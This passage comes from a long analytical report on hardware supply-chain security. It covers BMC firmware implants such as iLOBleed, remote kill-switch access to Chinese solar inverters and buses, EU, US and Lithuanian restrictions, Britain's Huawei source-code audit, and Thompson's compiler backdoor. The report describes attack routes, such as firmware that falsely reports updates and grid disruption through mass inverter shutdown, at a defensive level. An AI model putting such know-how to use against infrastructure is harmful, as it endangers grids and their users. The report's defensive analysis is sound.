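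But in eight years nobody has produced a board with an extra chip, an X-ray that others could check, or a recording of the traffic. This counts heavily against the story, because an added chip is far easier to find than altered transistors, and if almost 30 companies had received such boards, many engineers could have examined one. Nardello's sample could have missed a batch made for particular customers. A government might also have collected the affected boards and kept them secret, but such secrecy would have required many people at rival companies to stay silent for a long time.

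In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, a malicious implant it had found in the firmware of HPE's iLO4 baseboard management controllers (BMCs). The implant had been active since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, it blocked the update and falsely reported that the update had succeeded. HPE's controllers had a serious and widely exploited flaw that became public in 2017, so whoever wrote iLOBleed did not need access to a factory or a bribed supplier to install it.

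### Why an accidental flaw can be as useful as a planted one

The chip in Bloomberg's account and the AMI login flaw would have given an attacker almost the same remote control of a server's BMC, outside the view of the server's operating system. To plant a chip, an attacker needs agents in a factory and has to steer the boards to the right customers, and an inspector could later find the chip and trace it. Exploiting a programming mistake takes no agents or steering and leaves no such object. If an investigator later finds the mistake, it points to a careless programmer at AMI.

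A planted chip has two advantages over a programming flaw for the attacker. It stays on the board until somebody removes it, whereas a patch can close a flaw on every server at once. Anyone who finds a flaw can also use it, including the attacker's rivals and criminals whose clumsiness might alert the owner. An intelligence agency that wants dependable access to one target for ten years might still prefer a planted chip.

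The difference matters less to the owner. X-raying every board and finding nothing does not show that the BMC is safe, because genuine boards would also have carried AMI's flawed code. Searching the hardware for a country's tampering can therefore take attention away from flawed firmware, which is the more likely route. The code on a BMC may also come from a company in a friendly country, as AMI's and HPE's did.

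### Defending the controller

**A separate management network** is the most useful defence, because most of the remote attacks begin with a connection to the BMC. The owner puts all BMCs on a network that outsiders and ordinary staff computers cannot reach. CISA has ordered US federal agencies to take exposed management interfaces off the internet, or put them behind strict access controls, within 14 days of finding them.

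The separation is sometimes less complete than it looks on the network diagram. On some boards the BMC shares the server's ordinary network port, so it sits behind firewall rules written for the server. Moore also found that software with administrator rights on the server can often manage the BMC through internal connections that require no password. An intruder who gained those rights could take over the BMC and use it to reach all the others on the supposedly separate network. Owners can limit the damage by blocking BMCs from contacting one another. This precaution matters most for cloud companies that rent out whole servers, since their customers have administrator rights from the start.

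Owners who use newer management software may not need IPMI. Turning it off removes its password weakness but would not have stopped the 2025 attack on AMI's firmware, which exploited a flaw in Redfish, the web-based interface meant to replace IPMI.

**Firmware monitoring** compares the code on a BMC with a known good copy. SecurityWeek lists it among the measures that NSA and CISA recommend, along with strong passwords and regular updates. However, monitoring software often relies on the BMC to report which firmware it is running, and iLOBleed falsified that report. A check is much more reliable if a separate chip reads the BMC's storage directly, or if a technician takes the server out of service to read it. Even then, the check would miss an attacker who changes only the BMC's working memory, because the stored copy stays intact. Unexpected logins and connections on the management network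 may be easier to spot, because a BMC normally communicates with very few machines.

Signed firmware would have helped little in these cases. The two Supermicro flaws let attackers install malicious images despite signature checks, and the attackers who logged in to AMI's firmware without a password were exploiting AMI's own code, which would have passed such a check.

**Replacement** can mean the firmware or the hardware. Some operators install OpenBMC, whose open-source code makes a deliberate backdoor harder to hide. But in September 2026 runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra privileges, according to *Lights Out*, a post on the company's blog (todb, 2026). Google's researchers had found another critical login flaw in OpenBMC in 2021. Users can, however, repair the code themselves without waiting for a vendor.

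Switching to another brand of server may not reduce the risk much, because many brands use AMI's firmware. After a known intrusion, the safe course is to rewrite the BMC's storage chip with external equipment or replace the whole circuit board. Both require taking the server out of service. The operator of a data centre with thousands of identical machines would also have to decide how many to treat as compromised.

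## Solar inverters and electric buses with remote update links

Data-centre operators can put their BMCs on a private network. Solar inverters are harder to isolate, because their manufacturers usually stay connected to them over the internet after the sale, and many owners are households with no security staff. New city buses often have a similar link to their manufacturer. Manufacturers generally disclose these links and customers rely on them, so the dispute is over how a manufacturer, or a government giving it orders, could use them.

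### Why inverters are online, and how many could disturb a grid

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current that the grid carries. The inverter also controls how much power the installation delivers and disconnects it when grid conditions go outside set limits. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) calls the inverter the "brain" of an installation. The world has almost 3 terawatts of solar capacity, which supplies nearly 9% of global electricity and could not work without inverters.

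An inverter's internet connection lets owners follow its output on a phone and lets installers diagnose faults. Manufacturers use it to send new firmware and settings to thousands of units without visiting them. Christoph Podewils heads the European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), an association of European producers. He says that every inverter maker has this access, including the Chinese ones, Abnett, Twidale and Chestney report in *Analysis-EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*.

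Generation and consumption on a grid have to match from second to second. If a lot of generation suddenly disappears, the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls. Grid operators in continental Europe keep about 3 gigawatts (GW) of fast reserve, enough to cover the loss of two very large power-station units at once. If the loss is much bigger than the reserve, the frequency can fall until automatic equipment cuts off customers to save the rest of the grid. A large home inverter delivers about 10 kilowatts, so 300,000 of them at full output add up to 3 GW.

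*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (Davidson, Müller-Mienack and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe, gives the best-known estimate of the danger and uses the same figure. According to Energy Global's *New report*, the study found that a targeted compromise of 3 GW could have significant consequences for Europe's grid, and that more than a dozen Western and non-Western manufacturers control far more than that. The study rated three of 14 areas of risk as critical and six as high.

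ESMC, citing the DNV study, says that Huawei and Sungrow alone have remote access to 168 GW of solar capacity in Europe. Switching off 3 GW would take less than 2% of that capacity. Podewils gave the German broadcaster DW a higher threshold for major disruption, about 10 GW, which is still only 6% of the two companies' total.

These percentages assume that every panel is producing its rated power. Under heavy cloud the attacker would have to switch off many more inverters, and at night solar panels produce nothing. Many large plants also have firewalls, so the makers can probably reach less than 168 GW. But an attacker could wait for a sunny spring weekend, when demand is low and solar supplies much of it. Batteries would add to the effect, because a battery that switches from delivering 5 kW to drawing 5 kW changes the balance between supply and demand by 10 kW.

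Germany once created a similar problem without any attacker. Its rules required small solar systems to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. By about 2011 there were so many of these systems that disconnecting them all at once could have destabilised the grid, so the government ordered a change to the settings on more than 300,000 of them.

DW knows of no case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. Outsiders, as well as manufacturers, are a threat. The security company Bitdefender found flaws in the online platforms that two Chinese companies, Solarman and Deye, use to manage solar installations. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* puts the capacity connected to these platforms at 195 GW. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, partly by loading corrupted firmware. The farms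 kept generating, but grid operators lost contact with them.

### Undocumented radios in inverters and batteries

On 14 May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* raised the possibility of a second, hidden link. Two people told Reuters that US experts who take grid equipment apart to check for security problems had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of the two said that over the previous nine months the experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

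Utilities typically use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China. A hidden cellular radio would bypass the firewall because it has its own connection to the outside.

Both sources were anonymous because they did not have permission to speak to the press. They declined to name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, according to the version of the story reprinted in The Watch, a magazine for military and security professionals. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. The story also did not report whether the radios were switched on, had SIM cards or could reach the circuits that control power. A radio connected only to a temperature sensor could reveal information but not switch anything off.

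The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the finding. A spokesperson said manufacturers often fail to disclose and document functions, and that such a function "may not have malicious intent". China's embassy in Washington accused critics of overstretching the idea of national security and smearing the country's achievements. Huawei declined to comment. The trade publication pv magazine India (2025) said it could not verify the story, and the security expert Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo".

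Electronics companies often buy ready-made communication boards or build one circuit board for several markets, and leave in parts that some customers never use. This is a plausible innocent explanation for an unlisted radio, although a buyer would still have good reason to complain about it.

The story is believable, since cellular radios are cheap and anyone who opens the case can see one. But because a radio would be so easy to see, the lack of evidence is hard to excuse. A photograph and a model number would let any laboratory buy the same inverter and look inside. The Department of Energy has proposed an inventory of each product's software, which would only partly help. The inventory might list the program that operates a radio, but a buyer also needs a list of the hardware.

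### Deye's disabled inverters

Six months before the Reuters story, some inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message to contact the dealer. They came from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer whose hardware and software are also in inverters that the American company Sol-Ark sells under its own name.

The dispute appears to have been about sales territory. A consumer wiki run by Rossmann Group says Deye had an exclusive agreement with a US distributor and disabled units it thought had entered the country by other routes. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, noted that the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered affected owners discounted replacements, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*.

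Deye, however, told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had shown a pop-up message and that it had not controlled any device remotely. None of these sources is both independent and well documented, and the number of disabled units remains unknown.

Deye's denial could be literally true if the firmware automatically checked where the company had authorised each unit for use, so nobody had to send a command on the day. But BornCity reports that only inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests the connection played some part. Either way, equipment the owners had paid for stopped working because of a contract between two companies. This was a kill switch by the definition used here, and Deye didn't need a hidden radio to implement it.

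The incident was far too small to disturb a grid, but it shows that a manufacturer may use such a function for an ordinary business reason, without a government order.

### A Chinese bus inside a Norwegian mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, wanted to know whether a manufacturer could do something similar to a bus. In 2025 it tested a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from VDL of the Netherlands. Bus-News reports that the test, called "Lion Cage", took place in a mountain facility at Sandvika. The rock blocked outside signals, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025). Otherwise, a bus might have exchanged data with its maker over the mobile network while the testers were still working out what it does.

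Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong has direct digital access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. The connection runs over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reaches the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that, in theory, the manufacturer could stop the bus or make it unusable. It did not report stopping a bus this way or finding remote access to the steering or brakes. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures out.

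The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, which made it safer in this respect. But it was an older bus compared with a brand-new one, so the result is weak evidence about whether new European buses have such links.

Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. Before the platform's provider fixed them, an outsider might have been able to misuse Yutong's link without the company's knowledge. Norway has about 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz.

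Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that the company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. Yutong also said it keeps its EU vehicle data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

This conflicts with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply. The two may disagree partly because Yutong describes which updates it sends and how it gets permission, while Ruter describes what the connection can reach. Ruter's finding is more useful for judging the risk because a company can change its own rules. Yutong could strengthen its case by letting an independent laboratory try to send an unapproved update to the power system.

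Ruter kept its buses and changed how they connect. The Yutong bus has only one outside connection to its critical systems, so the bus is easy to disconnect. Ruter is adding firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach a bus. It is also setting stricter security requirements for future purchases and working with the Norwegian authorities on national rules.

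Ruter thinks this will become harder. It compares the technology in today's buses to that of a 2016 car. As manufacturers add driver assistance and automation, they will connect more of a bus's systems to one another, and a single firewall may no longer be enough.

### Keeping control on site

An inverter must be able to disconnect from the grid, because otherwise it could electrocute someone repairing a line that is supposed to be dead. Firmware controls when it disconnects, so the same safety circuit could be used to cause a blackout. A manufacturer could sign an update that changes the grid frequency at which the inverter disconnects, or makes it disconnect at noon on a certain date. Someone who took the inverter apart before the update would find nothing wrong.

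Owners of offline Deye inverters discovered that cutting the link prevents this, but they also lose remote monitoring and face the same dilemma over security fixes as owners of AMD processors. A less drastic option is a firewall, which can let the inverter report its output while blocking commands from outside, although it may not detect a command hidden in a reply to the inverter's own request.

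For a solar farm or a bus fleet, a gateway under the operator's control is probably the best compromise. All traffic passes through a computer that the operator owns, and the manufacturer can offer an update but cannot install it. The operator can then roll out updates in stages, though this still misses code set to activate later. The gateway needs careful protection, because anyone who takes it over can reach everything behind it. A hidden cellular radio would bypass the gateway, so the operator should open a few units to check for one.

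Limits enforced in hardware still work after malicious firmware is installed. A separate relay can disconnect an inverter that pushes the voltage too high, and fixed circuits can stop a battery from overcharging. Engineers could also give each unit a different built-in delay before it reconnects, to prevent an attacker from switching thousands on and off at the same time. These limits reduce physical damage, but they cannot keep an inverter generating if its firmware shuts it down.

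Households are the hardest to protect because few will run a gateway. In 2024 SolarPower Europe proposed that the EU or national governments add a security layer to monitor the commands that manufacturers send to large numbers of small devices, according to pv magazine's *SolarPower Europe calls for stronger cybersecurity measures* (2024). This layer could stop an order to shut down many devices at once, but only if it can block commands as well as record them.

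*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, from the trade association SolarPower Europe, also proposes rules modelled on EU data protection law. Companies could control large groups of home systems only from the EU or from places with equivalent security. India already requires inverters in its rooftop subsidy scheme to send data only to servers in India. A government can inspect or seize local servers, but they don't help much if engineers abroad can log in to them or if a manufacturer in another country keeps the signing key.

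### What governments have restricted

By late 2026 several governments had gone beyond technical rules and restricted the suppliers themselves or their access.

| Government | Main restriction | Effect on installed inverters |
|---|---|---|
| EU, funding guidance | No EU money for projects with inverters from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | None |
| EU, draft Cybersecurity Act | Power to ban individual high-risk suppliers from critical infrastructure | Could require removal |
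| Lithuania | Limits on remote control by Chinese manufacturers | Covered since May 2026 |
| United States | No approval for new foreign-made models that connect to the grid and can be controlled remotely | None |

The European Commission adopted its funding guidance in April 2026. The requirements took effect in November for grid-connected projects and will apply to off-grid projects from April 2027, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers* reports that they also cover battery storage and Chinese-controlled factories in Europe. Producers from partners such as Japan and South Korea remain eligible.

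The ban's scope was unclear for months. SolarPower Europe complained that the lack of written guidance was delaying projects, according to TaiyangNews' *SolarPower Europe Seeks Clarity On EU Inverter Funding Ban*. This may be why estimates of the ban's effect differ so much. Abnett and colleagues calculated in June that it would affect at least 14 GW of new solar capacity, more than a fifth of what the EU installs in a year. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated a little over 28 GW from 2026 to 2030, as TaiyangNews' *Wood Mackenzie* reports.

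The revised Cybersecurity Act would go further because it would apply regardless of who pays for a project. In January 2026 the Commission proposed letting the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks and then exclude suppliers with ties to them from essential infrastructure. It also proposed a 36-month deadline for removing high-risk equipment from mobile networks, but member states wanted a more flexible one, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Britain had already set a deadline for removing Huawei's 5G equipment.

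At the end of November the member states reportedly dropped country designation as well. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) cites Politico reporting that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. The member states kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that Huawei remains exposed to restrictions. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat. The Parliament still has to agree to the final text, so the Act does not yet restrict anyone.

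A company-by-company approach lets regulators consider a supplier's conduct and products. But it is slower, and a banned company could try to sell the same inverter under another brand, much as Deye's hardware reaches American customers under Sol-Ark's name.

Lithuania's parliament passed a law in November 2024 to limit Chinese manufacturers' remote access to solar and wind plants, according to PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China*. The rules have applied to new plants since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026, and some older plants need new equipment to comply. The rules cover only installations above 100 kilowatts, so almost all household systems are exempt.

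On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List, which bars new models from getting the approval they need for sale. It narrowed the entry on 20 August. Troutman's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) explains that the rule now covers grid-connected inverters that have a remote communication part or can accept one, even if the factory leaves it out. The rule names no country, but lawyers widely understand it as aimed at China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

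Models that already had approval can stay on sale. A waiver issued with the July listing also allows certain software and firmware changes to them, according to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Owners need such a waiver to get security fixes, but it leaves open the update channel that worries officials most.

### Whether to exclude suppliers

Supporters of exclusion argue that nobody needs to prove sabotage, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, the manufacturers have access to the inverters, and a test today cannot show what firmware a company will sign during a war. China applies much the same reasoning when it keeps Nvidia's chips out of state-funded data centres. PV Tech reports that a 2019 Chinese law also forbids remote control of devices in any of the country's networks, including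 the power grid.

Opponents of excluding Chinese inverters point out that the public evidence against them is thin, consisting mainly of an anonymous account of radios and a commercial dispute over a small number of units. Public databases list dozens of vulnerabilities in inverters from leading Western and Chinese makers, and some of these flaws reportedly allow full remote control. A criminal who breaks into a European manufacturer's servers could shut down its inverters too. Exclusion therefore protects against orders from Beijing but does little against hackers unless the replacements are more secure.

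Cost is a fairly weak objection for large plants. The IEA found that inverters for such plants cost about $13 more per kilowatt in key EU markets than in China, a premium of around 75%. That is just under 2% of the cost of the whole plant, which is about $760 per kilowatt. If all of the 14 GW that Abnett and colleagues counted were large plants, the extra cost would be about $180 million a year. For homes, the premium is about 3–4% of the installation cost with ordinary inverters, and around 20% with microinverters (small units attached to individual panels) or hybrid models that also manage a battery.

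Supply could be a bigger problem than price. European factories can make about 95 GW of inverters a year, slightly more than the region's demand, but they don't always make the models customers want. The Austrian manufacturer Fronius says Western companies could meet European demand within a year. The head of the Czech Solar Association, which counts Huawei among its members, expects installations to fall by at least two-thirds over the next few years. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome. Central and Eastern Europe would probably suffer most, because many projects there depend on EU money and Chinese companies provide much of the local technical support.

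The effects of China's response are harder to estimate. China challenged the draft Cybersecurity Act at the World Trade Organization in June, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), and threatened the United States with countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026). Europe buys 98% of its imported solar panels and 88% of its imported lithium-ion batteries from China, so retaliation could slow solar power far more than the inverter rules would.

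For new large plants, paying 2% more seems reasonable to avoid depending on a supplier that a hostile government could command. But the funding ban leaves in place the more than 200 GW of Chinese inverter capacity already connected to Europe's grid, which would take years to replace. Restricting remote access, as Lithuania has done, reduces the risk much sooner and works whichever country the manufacturer comes from, but no government in Europe has yet found a good way to do it for millions of homes.

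## Britain's audit of Huawei equipment

Huawei makes telephone and broadband equipment as well as inverters. Britain was managing the risk of using the telephone and broadband equipment long before European governments restricted Chinese inverters. From 2010 it relied mainly on inspection. British specialists read Huawei's source code, the text that programmers write, and tested equipment that telecom operators were using or had ordered. The audit left an unusually detailed public record of what inspectors can achieve when the vendor cooperates.

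### Inspectors on the vendor's payroll

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over what it examined. The NCSC is Britain's cybersecurity agency and part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence service.

Huawei paid the centre's inspectors and so might have influenced them. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised this arrangement as self-policing in 2013, and in 2014 the government set up a board to supervise the centre. The head of the NCSC chairs the board, and a senior Huawei executive is deputy chair. Other members come from government departments and from operators such as BT and Vodafone. The board works by consensus, but when members disagree, GCHQ decides.

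The centre had about 40 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. In 2017 three of them failed the vetting and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

When the staff found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. But if the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the NCSC could delay giving Huawei the full details so that British operators could protect themselves first. The NCSC did this in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

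Every year the government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. They found no major problems, but in 2019 Huawei saw three reports on low-impact flaws before the centre had formally sent them to the NCSC or the operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that in 2020 Huawei was late with six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested.

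The board's members, including those from Huawei, unanimously approved all four annual reports from 2018 to 2021, so it is hard to dismiss the reports' criticism of the company as politically motivated.

### Matching the source code to the running program

Inspectors read source code, but a telephone network runs binaries, the files of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. Suppose inspectors find nothing wrong with a base station's source code, which contains the rule "if the password is correct, let the user in". The vendor could still compile and ship a different version, with the rule "if the password is correct or is *heron*, let the user in". The two programs behave identically for anyone who doesn't know the extra password.

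To rule this out, the inspectors can compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the file installed in the network. If every byte matches, and they can trust the compiler, the running program came from the code they read.

However, builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. If the compiler writes the date into the file, a build made in Shenzhen on Monday will differ by a few bytes from one made in Banbury on Thursday. A different compiler version could change millions of bytes, of which the extra password might account for only a few dozen. Engineers therefore try to make builds repeatable by fixing the compiler version, the settings and everything else that affects the output. The centre's standard, which it called binary equivalence, allowed the files to differ as long as the centre could explain any remaining differences.

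The centre first tried to establish binary equivalence in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's delivery team had been sending it only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to send the full code, and it finished doing so the following year. Every new package was larger than the one it replaced.

Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own builds. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the company's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same source. After much work, Huawei and the centre achieved a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software their networks didn't have.

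By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. The board reported eight again for 2020 but did not make clear whether they were the same ones. The NCSC doubted that this progress would last, because each match took a special project for Britain instead of coming routinely from Huawei's build process. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The last published report covers events only up to that month, so there is no public evidence of whether Huawei kept the promise.

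### Thompson's dishonest compiler

Comparing builds doesn't help if the compiler itself has been tampered with. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this argument in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler with two hidden rules. The first adds a secret password to the login program when the compiler compiles it, and the second adds both rules to any new version of the compiler. The attacker can then delete the rules from the compiler's source code, because the compiled version will pass them on.

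An inspector could read the source code of both programs and find nothing. If the inspector and the vendor used the same compiler, their builds would match, and both would contain the secret password.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The inspector gets a second compiler from an independent source and uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler, which the inspector uses to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden rule and was built by compiling that source code with itself, the final result should match the suspect compiler byte for byte. A hidden rule would show up as a difference, unless the attacker had planted the same rule in the second compiler. Wheeler tried the method on GCC, a widely used open-source compiler,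 and on a compiler with a planted attack, which the method exposed.

Thompson's attack is therefore not a reason to give up on auditing source code, but Wheeler's method for detecting it works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. Some of Huawei's tools did not, so the centre could not have used the method to check them. The published reports contain no sign that anyone had tampered with those tools.

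### What the inspectors found

| Report | Year examined | Product evaluations | Assurance that Britain could manage the risks | Did Chinese state interference cause the defects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | 27 | Limited | No view given |
| 2019 | 2018 | 39 | Limited | NCSC believed not |
| 2020 | 2019 | 42 | Limited | NCSC believed not |
| 2021 | 2020 | 24 | No level given | No view given |

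The board lowered its assurance to "limited" in the 2018 report, partly because it couldn't trace the running programs back to the source code. It had also learned that security-critical software from another company would lose long-term support in 2020, although Huawei planned to support many of the products containing it for longer. The software included an old operating system in which all programs shared the same memory, so a flaw in any of them could give an attacker control of the rest.

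In 2018 the centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and repair every copy. The newer version had only six complete copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

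The inspectors also checked whether Huawei followed its own coding rules. Since 2013 the rules had required programmers to use safe versions of certain functions, such as those that copy data in memory. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11% of the direct calls to copying functions still used unsafe versions. In some places programmers had redefined a safe function's name so that it ran the unsafe one, which an auditor searching the source code for unsafe functions could easily have missed. The NCSC thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

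The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators that year and significantly more in 2019. The worst in 2019 were critical flaws in broadband equipment that users could reach from outside, and operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to limit the risk. Huawei fixed them on time, but its patch added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited these vulnerabilities in Britain.

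Huawei accepted the criticism. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* described a programme to improve its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion, but the board wanted to see results first.

By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported. Huawei and the operators had also updated or replaced 52% of the circuit boards with the old operating system, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life. But the oversight board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering. It expected to be able to give better assurance once a planned telecoms security law was in force.

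The board could offer even "limited assurance" only because the centre knew the equipment's defects well and the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair them in an emergency. The term did not mean that the equipment was nearly safe, and the board expected new products to be harder to manage.

The NCSC attributed the defects to poor basic engineering, which credibly explains 70 copies of the same library. The board said its reports contained its full analysis, with no confidential annex. However, the NCSC's statement covers only the defects the centre found, and a deliberately planted bug would have been well hidden among several hundred real mistakes. Chinese intelligence could also have used the accidental flaws.

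The reports don't show whether Huawei's code was worse than that of its rivals Ericsson and Nokia. Huawei was the only supplier for which the NCSC had agreed an arrangement of this kind.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G anyway

In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of 5G networks but allow it up to 35% of the access network, which connects phones to masts. It reversed this decision on 14 July. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and had until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020).

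The government's stated reason was a US sanction from May 2020 that restricted the use of US technology, anywhere in the world, to make Huawei-designed chips. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or develop its own tools for designing and making chips. It called the second option "a truly Herculean task". The centre would then have to inspect unfamiliar tools and products, and the NCSC thought it might never gain confidence in them.

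The sanction also threatened the audit directly. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so the US rule appeared to prevent Huawei from sending it affected equipment, designs and compiled programs. Huawei and the NCSC got around this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company that was not under sanctions.

The audit influenced how the government saw Huawei, although the oversight board had no input into the 2020 decisions and no backdoor found in Banbury prompted them. NCSC (2020) gave the poor engineering that the centre had documented as one reason for treating the company as a high-risk vendor. It also cited Huawei's large market share, Chinese cyberattacks on Britain, and a 2017 Chinese law under which Beijing could order the company to act against British interests. All these reasons already applied in January, when the government still thought limited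 use was acceptable.

The sanction therefore plausibly explains the change in July, but political pressure may also have contributed. The US government had lobbied hard for a ban, and 38 of the British government's MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March.

The removal became legally binding in October 2022, when the government used new powers to designate Huawei, as its *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* explains. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* also gives 31 December 2023 as the deadline for removing Huawei from the network core. The new law introduced security duties for operators whatever equipment they use, and in June 2026 the government published its response on a planned revision of the accompanying code of practice, according to Jackson (2026) in *Gov Publish Response to Revision of UK Telecommunications Security Code*.

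The public can no longer follow the audit, even though British networks still contain Huawei equipment. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, citing *The Telegraph*, reports that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided in 2021 to stop publishing the annual reports. It is unclear whether the board still writes them.

### An audit centre for AI accelerators

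A government that uses Nvidia's accelerators could ask for a similar centre. Huawei probably accepted British inspectors because it wanted to keep selling to British operators, and a large enough customer might have the same influence over Nvidia. There is also an American precedent in Microsoft, which has let governments inspect Windows source code since 2003. China was among the first to sign up.

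But Nvidia could not grant all the necessary access by itself, because the other companies whose code runs in its servers would also have to agree. US export rules can cover technical information as well as products, so Nvidia might need a licence to show its source code to Chinese inspectors. The US government could also withdraw permission later. The 2020 sanction shows that a change in US rules can quickly disrupt an audit that both the vendor and the customer want to continue.

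An inspecting government also learns about flaws in products the vendor sells worldwide. British intelligence learned of Huawei's vulnerabilities no later than Huawei did, and sometimes knew the details earlier. If Chinese inspectors found a serious flaw in Nvidia's firmware, their government might keep it secret and use it against American data centres. Nvidia could require the inspectors to work in a secure room and report everything they found, but it couldn't stop them from remembering a flaw they hadn't reported. An audit centre in a friendly country, such as a European one, seems much more realistic.

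The inspectors would need the source code for the accelerator's driver, control processor and security processor. They would also need the code for the BMC and the network card, the two starting points for Eclypsium's attack on a running model. To check for binary equivalence, they would need the compilers and build settings. They would have to leave the vendor's signature out of the comparison because they could not reproduce it without the signing key. If the vendor encrypts its firmware, they would also need a decrypted copy.

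A similar audit of a single type of server looks manageable. The British centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 with about 40 staff, and Nvidia's DGX B300 has firmware for 21 kinds of component. This comparison is rough because evaluations vary a lot in size. Language models could now do part of the reading, as they did for Moore's team.

Source code reveals little about a chip's finished circuits. The Huawei reports deal almost entirely with software, and the centre expected to need more hardware specialists once Huawei started replacing American components. An audit of accelerators would also need chip imaging, which nobody has shown to work on chips that large.

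Any result would apply only to the release the inspectors had examined. The oversight board warned that a single good build would provide "no confidence" in a product's long-term security. Huawei made inspection harder by supplying five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators and issuing patches that changed much of the code. The centre therefore had to analyse different code for each operator. With one version for all operators and repeatable builds, inspectors could concentrate on the lines changed since the last release.

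Even then, customers who installed only audited firmware would have to wait for every security fix. They could install urgent fixes first and have them audited afterwards, but a vendor acting under government orders could label a hostile update as urgent.

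## What attestation on Nvidia GPUs proves, and where it has been broken

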